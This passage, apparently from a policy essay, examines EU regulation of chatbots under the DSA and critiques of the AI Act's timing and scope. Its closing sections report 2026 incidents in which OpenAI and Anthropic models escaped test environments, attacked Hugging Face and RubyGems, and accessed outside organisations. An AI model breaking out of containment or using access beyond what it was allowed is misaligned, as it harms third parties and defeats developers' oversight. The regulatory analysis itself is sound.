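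The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" in a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

The DSA clearly covers ChatGPT's web search. ChatGPT automatically searches the live web when a question needs it, then returns an answer with links. The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format", so a paragraph qualifies as well as a list.

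Whether the DSA covers ChatGPT conversations that don't use web search is disputed. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, draws on reporting by Politico to give the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, as Yaşar does for Grok. In practice, search and conversation will be hard to separate because a single conversation can move in and out of search.

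The AI Act is the main law governing the underlying model, but the DSA may also apply to it indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should consider how the model's training and design affect the sources it selects and the answers it gives. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, raised the possibility that researchers' right to data could extend to training data or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. She did so before the designation, in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), and the Commission has not yet settled the question.

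ChatGPT has had the general duties of an online search engine since 2024. The stricter ones start in January 2027, four months after the designation. OpenAI will have to:

- assess and reduce systemic risks, and repeat the assessment before launching features with a critical impact on them;
- pay for an independent audit every year and set up a separate compliance function;
- give vetted researchers access to data;
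- offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling;
- publish a searchable record of its advertisements;
- report on content moderation twice a year.

Some of these duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats might satisfy the rule on profiling. But someone may still mention their job, health and politics in one conversation, and the system will use all of it in later answers. Advertising raises a similar problem. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets a week before the designation, and advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where they want their ads to appear. OpenAI could argue that these hints describe topics rather than groups of people and so need not go into the public record, but Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to rule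 that they must.

### Should a platform law cover chatbots?

The main legal objection to applying the DSA to chatbots is that the law regulates intermediaries, companies that carry or store information supplied by others. A chatbot's user supplies only the prompt, and the company's system writes the answer. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three basic categories: transmitting information, storing it temporarily to speed up transmission, or hosting it. He accepted that some features were search, but wanted to separate tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers. He and Calvet-Bademunt had earlier warned that "systemic risk" is vague in both laws, and that a political body like the Commission could use it to restrict lawful speech.

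Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) take the opposite view in *Between search and platform*. They argue that search engines are a kind of hosting service, because they store users' queries, and that ChatGPT combines a search engine with elements of a platform. Its platform side includes custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can configure and share. They also argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine when it answers from its training alone, since it still meets the user's need for information. This goes too far, because the DSA's definition requires a service to search, in principle, all websites, and a model answering from its training searches none. Their case is much stronger when ChatGPT searches the web, especially now that Google and Bing put AI-written summaries above their results.

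Another reason to apply the DSA is that the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to the model, while some safeguards belong in the finished product. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), give the example of a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The developer can test and filter the model, but the app also needs to warn users, stop the conversation or contact emergency services. Bassini and Palumbo argue that the DSA could fill this gap, and that it would be odd for it to cover a chatbot inside a social network but not an equally popular one on its own website.

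In exchange, Bassini and Palumbo would give chatbot companies the DSA's protection from liability for illegal content, even though they recognise that the output may not be third-party content. This is a large concession, because a social network has the protection on the grounds that it did not write the posts, whereas an AI company designs and trains the system that writes the answers. Stan argues that the Commission avoided this problem by calling ChatGPT a search engine instead of a platform. But the DSA also defines a search engine as an intermediary service, without making clear which liability exemption, if any, applies to it. If someone sues OpenAI over a defamatory answer, the designation will not settle whether OpenAI is protected.

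## Did Europe draw too strong a lesson from social media?

Critics of the AI Act mostly attack the law itself and rarely mention social media, so their arguments bear only indirectly on Vestager's lesson. They argue that the Act came before lawmakers understood the technology, that it slows Europe's economy, that existing law would have been enough, or that EU institutions pass laws for their own reasons. The argument that the Act came too early has the most evidence. Legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT, and lawyers now disagree about whether it covers models that escape during testing. Child-safety groups and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, make the opposite criticism, that Europe passed its laws early, enforces them late and is now retreating from them.

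### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but cannot foresee what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma.

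After seeing what went wrong when Europe waited to regulate platforms, Vestager concluded that it should act sooner on AI. But a government that acts sooner has to guess at the harms. Europe's experience with social media is little help in making those guesses, because the Commission had well over a decade of evidence about platforms when it proposed the DSA.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, whether Europe drew too strong a lesson depends on how much the AI Act's drafters got wrong and how easily the EU can fix it.

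### Did the law come too early?

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. *The European Union AI Act*, published in early 2024 by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, explains why they were hard to add. Product safety law works for a product with a single purpose, because the maker can assess the risks of that use. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has almost unlimited uses, and nobody can assess them all. Legislators tried to get around this with a general obligation to avoid harm to fundamental rights. Bruegel cites Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament, as saying that this mix of product safety and fundamental rights does not suit AI models.

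Bruegel also doubted that regulators could judge systemic risk one model at a time, since companies were already connecting models to other software through apps and plugins. That objection is stronger now that models act as agents on outside systems.

Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft of the AI Act, has become one of the law's harshest critics. "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created," he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025, as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to finish its version of the text. Legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models to a nearly complete law without changing its risk categories. Their terms were ending in spring 2024, and Mazzini said "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". He wants the EU to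 stop the Act or change it substantially. "It would have been better to close specific legal gaps," he said. He now doubts whether AI should be regulated at all.

Mazzini's account is better evidence against rushing than against acting early. The Commission wrote the 2021 draft before any public alarm about chatbots. The chapter he describes as rushed was a late response to a product that millions of people were already using, and Vestager had wanted Europe to avoid responding that late.

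The best reply to the charge that the Act came too early is that the EU can adjust it. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, another Brussels think tank, writes that the Commission can add new high-risk uses and change the rules on which models pose a systemic risk. Many duties also set a broad outcome instead of a method. For example, a company must take "appropriate" measures, and what counts as appropriate can become stricter as the technology improves. Virkkunen made a similar argument in October 2026, when some technology companies called the rules outdated. She told Reuters that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026).

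This flexibility also makes the law harder to plan around, and Collingridge's advice does not resolve that conflict. Meyers points out that investors may fund a product that falls outside the high-risk category, only for the Commission to move it inside and ruin the business case. He therefore advises the Commission to be cautious about widening the law's scope.

The EU has already made one correction, the Digital Omnibus, which took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. That is quick for an EU law. But the Omnibus mainly changed dates and left in place the structure that Zenner and Mazzini object to.

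### Does the Act cost Europe growth?

In a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, found that the productivity gap with the United States comes largely from America's ability to adopt new technology quickly across its economy. Meyers applies this to AI. Services make up 70% of Europe's economy, and Europe missed the productivity boom that information technology brought to American services in the 1990s. The gap could widen if European companies are slow to adopt AI as well.

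In a speech in September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the Act's next stage, the high-risk rules, until their drawbacks were clearer, according to Silicon Continent. He also wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. This contradicts Vestager's lesson more directly than the complaints about cost do, because Europe waited for demonstrated risk with platforms. There is also a practical problem, because a regulator needs records of how a hiring tool performed to judge it by its results, and the rules Draghi wanted to pause include the duty to build in logging.

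The figures that critics cite say little about the AI Act itself:

| Figure | Source | Connection to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 13.48% of European firms actively use AI | Eurostat, January 2025, cited by Meyers | None of the Act's duties applied yet |
| US companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU 3 | Silicon Continent | None of the Act's duties applied yet |
| Data costs for EU businesses rose 20% relative to American ones | Draghi, cited by Silicon Continent | Concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018 |

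Companies and investors can react to a law before it applies, so the dates do not rule out an effect. Meyers writes that technology companies appear to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each pupil and would not enter the European market because the product would soon be illegal there. Most of what the entrepreneur described would be high-risk, which means legal but subject to checks and documentation. The Act does ban one feature, inferring pupils' emotions to respond to their frustration. These cases show that the Act can deter companies, but neither source estimates how much growth Europe loses as a result.

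Citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Meyers writes that other factors seem to play a much bigger role than regulation in Europe's weak growth, and that a single EU law can help companies by replacing 27 national ones. But national authorities interpreted the GDPR in different ways, and he fears the same will happen with the AI Act, which relies on an even more complicated network of authorities. He therefore draws a lesson about consistent enforcement from an earlier digital law, whereas Vestager's lesson was about timing.

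Vestager made the opposite claim, that rules make people more willing to adopt AI, but it is no better supported. Neither side can measure the effect of the high-risk rules until those rules apply.

### Would existing law have been enough?

At a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, the United States argued for relying on existing law. The meeting produced G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments should apply the rules each sector already has and write new ones only for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They should also weigh the downsides of delaying or forgoing useful technology. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS (2026), and G20 leaders were due to adopt the text at their December summit in Florida.

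Under the principles, governments should also learn from how older technologies developed under earlier policies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against treating each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). Vestager would probably have agreed, since she too was reasoning from an older technology, but they disagree about what to learn from that history.

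The Carolina Principles are less hostile to the AI Act than press coverage suggested. They contain no clause against creating new AI regulators, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that they urge countries not to create them. The Commission could accept the principles' wording and still argue that the AI Act fills a gap. That argument is good for general-purpose models, which belong to no single sector, so no sector's regulator is responsible for them. It is weaker for AI inside products that the EU already regulates. The Omnibus largely moved AI in machinery back to the machinery law, which is close to what the principles recommend and to Mazzini's preference for closing specific gaps.

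Virkkunen, who attended the meeting, replied in comments to Axios, quoted by Stan, that the differences between the two systems "are not so big when we look at it in practice." She said that Europe regulates in advance, while American rules often come through court cases and US states have hundreds of rules of their own.

Stan tests this against a settlement that Meta reached with 51 attorneys general in August 2026. Meta agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and to limit them to two hours a day across both. The settlement supports Virkkunen's view that American courts can produce the kind of protection Europe writes into law. But it binds only one company, and it came 22 years after Facebook's launch, an example of the delay that Vestager regretted.

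Europe has not been faster on this point, since the EU Kids Act, which would also set a daily limit for teenagers, is still a proposal.

### Did the lesson cause the law at all?

Silicon Continent instead attributes the AI Act to the incentives of politicians and officials, which would make the comparison with social media at most a convenient justification. The EU's budget is about 1% of the bloc's gross national income, and the EU cannot levy taxes directly. It argues that officials who cannot spend much make their careers by passing laws. Members of the European Parliament willingly support them because legislating is their job, and national ministers want to be seen to act. Once a law exists, the people who fought over its wording are reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

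The incentives are real, but they were just as strong between 2000 and 2020, when the EU left its basic rules for online services almost unchanged while Facebook and YouTube grew. Something else must explain why the Commission then proposed two platform laws and an AI law within five months. Experience with platforms is a plausible explanation, although the commissioners' speeches cannot prove it.

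Before the Omnibus, Silicon Continent also wrote that Brussels had no mechanism to encourage self-correction. The Omnibus shows that the EU could at least postpone its own rules under pressure. Even if officials had selfish reasons to pass the AI Act, the argument for acting before harms become entrenched could still be right.

### Early law, late enforcement

Corporate Europe Observatory and the child-safety groups have a point about enforcement. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The duties on general-purpose models already applied then, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident and that the Commission has acknowledged the company did not.

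In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission's AI enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after these disclosures. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff.

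The Commission then moved fairly quickly. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). That is almost one company for every member of the unit's staff. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, a Commission spokesman said in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation. Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, as saying that requests alone "are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

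Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. If he is right, Europe has gained less from passing the law early than it could have.

The charge that Europe retreated is only partly fair. The Omnibus delayed the rules on lending and education, which cover the kind of decisions Vestager had stressed. But the technical standards were not ready, and the same amendment left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged and banned "nudification" systems, a ban that protects children among others.

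### Does the Act cover models that escape during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission has asked developers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission says it also convened the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 9 October to discuss the loss of control over models.

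On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act does not address a model that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but gets out and attacks a real website.

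The Commission reads the law broadly. It told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, which the Commission would decide case by case. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

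Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies legal certainty. He said the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption does cover these incidents. Uuk replied that the law cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

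This is the practical consequence of the choice that Bruegel and Zenner criticised. Product law can safely leave the development of a lift unregulated, because a faulty lift cannot hurt anyone until the manufacturer installs it, but an AI model with internet access can do damage before its developer has decided whether to sell it. The drafters borrowed a rule that made sense for older products, and five years later it is the main legal obstacle to the Commission's first big cases.

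Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, concluded in MLex that the Act "is not enough to regulate frontier AI models". The Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so he overstated part of his case when he said the AI Office cannot keep one off the European market. But withdrawal does little about a model that has not been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut the model down and switched to another. He would rather regulators set conditions for testing, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.
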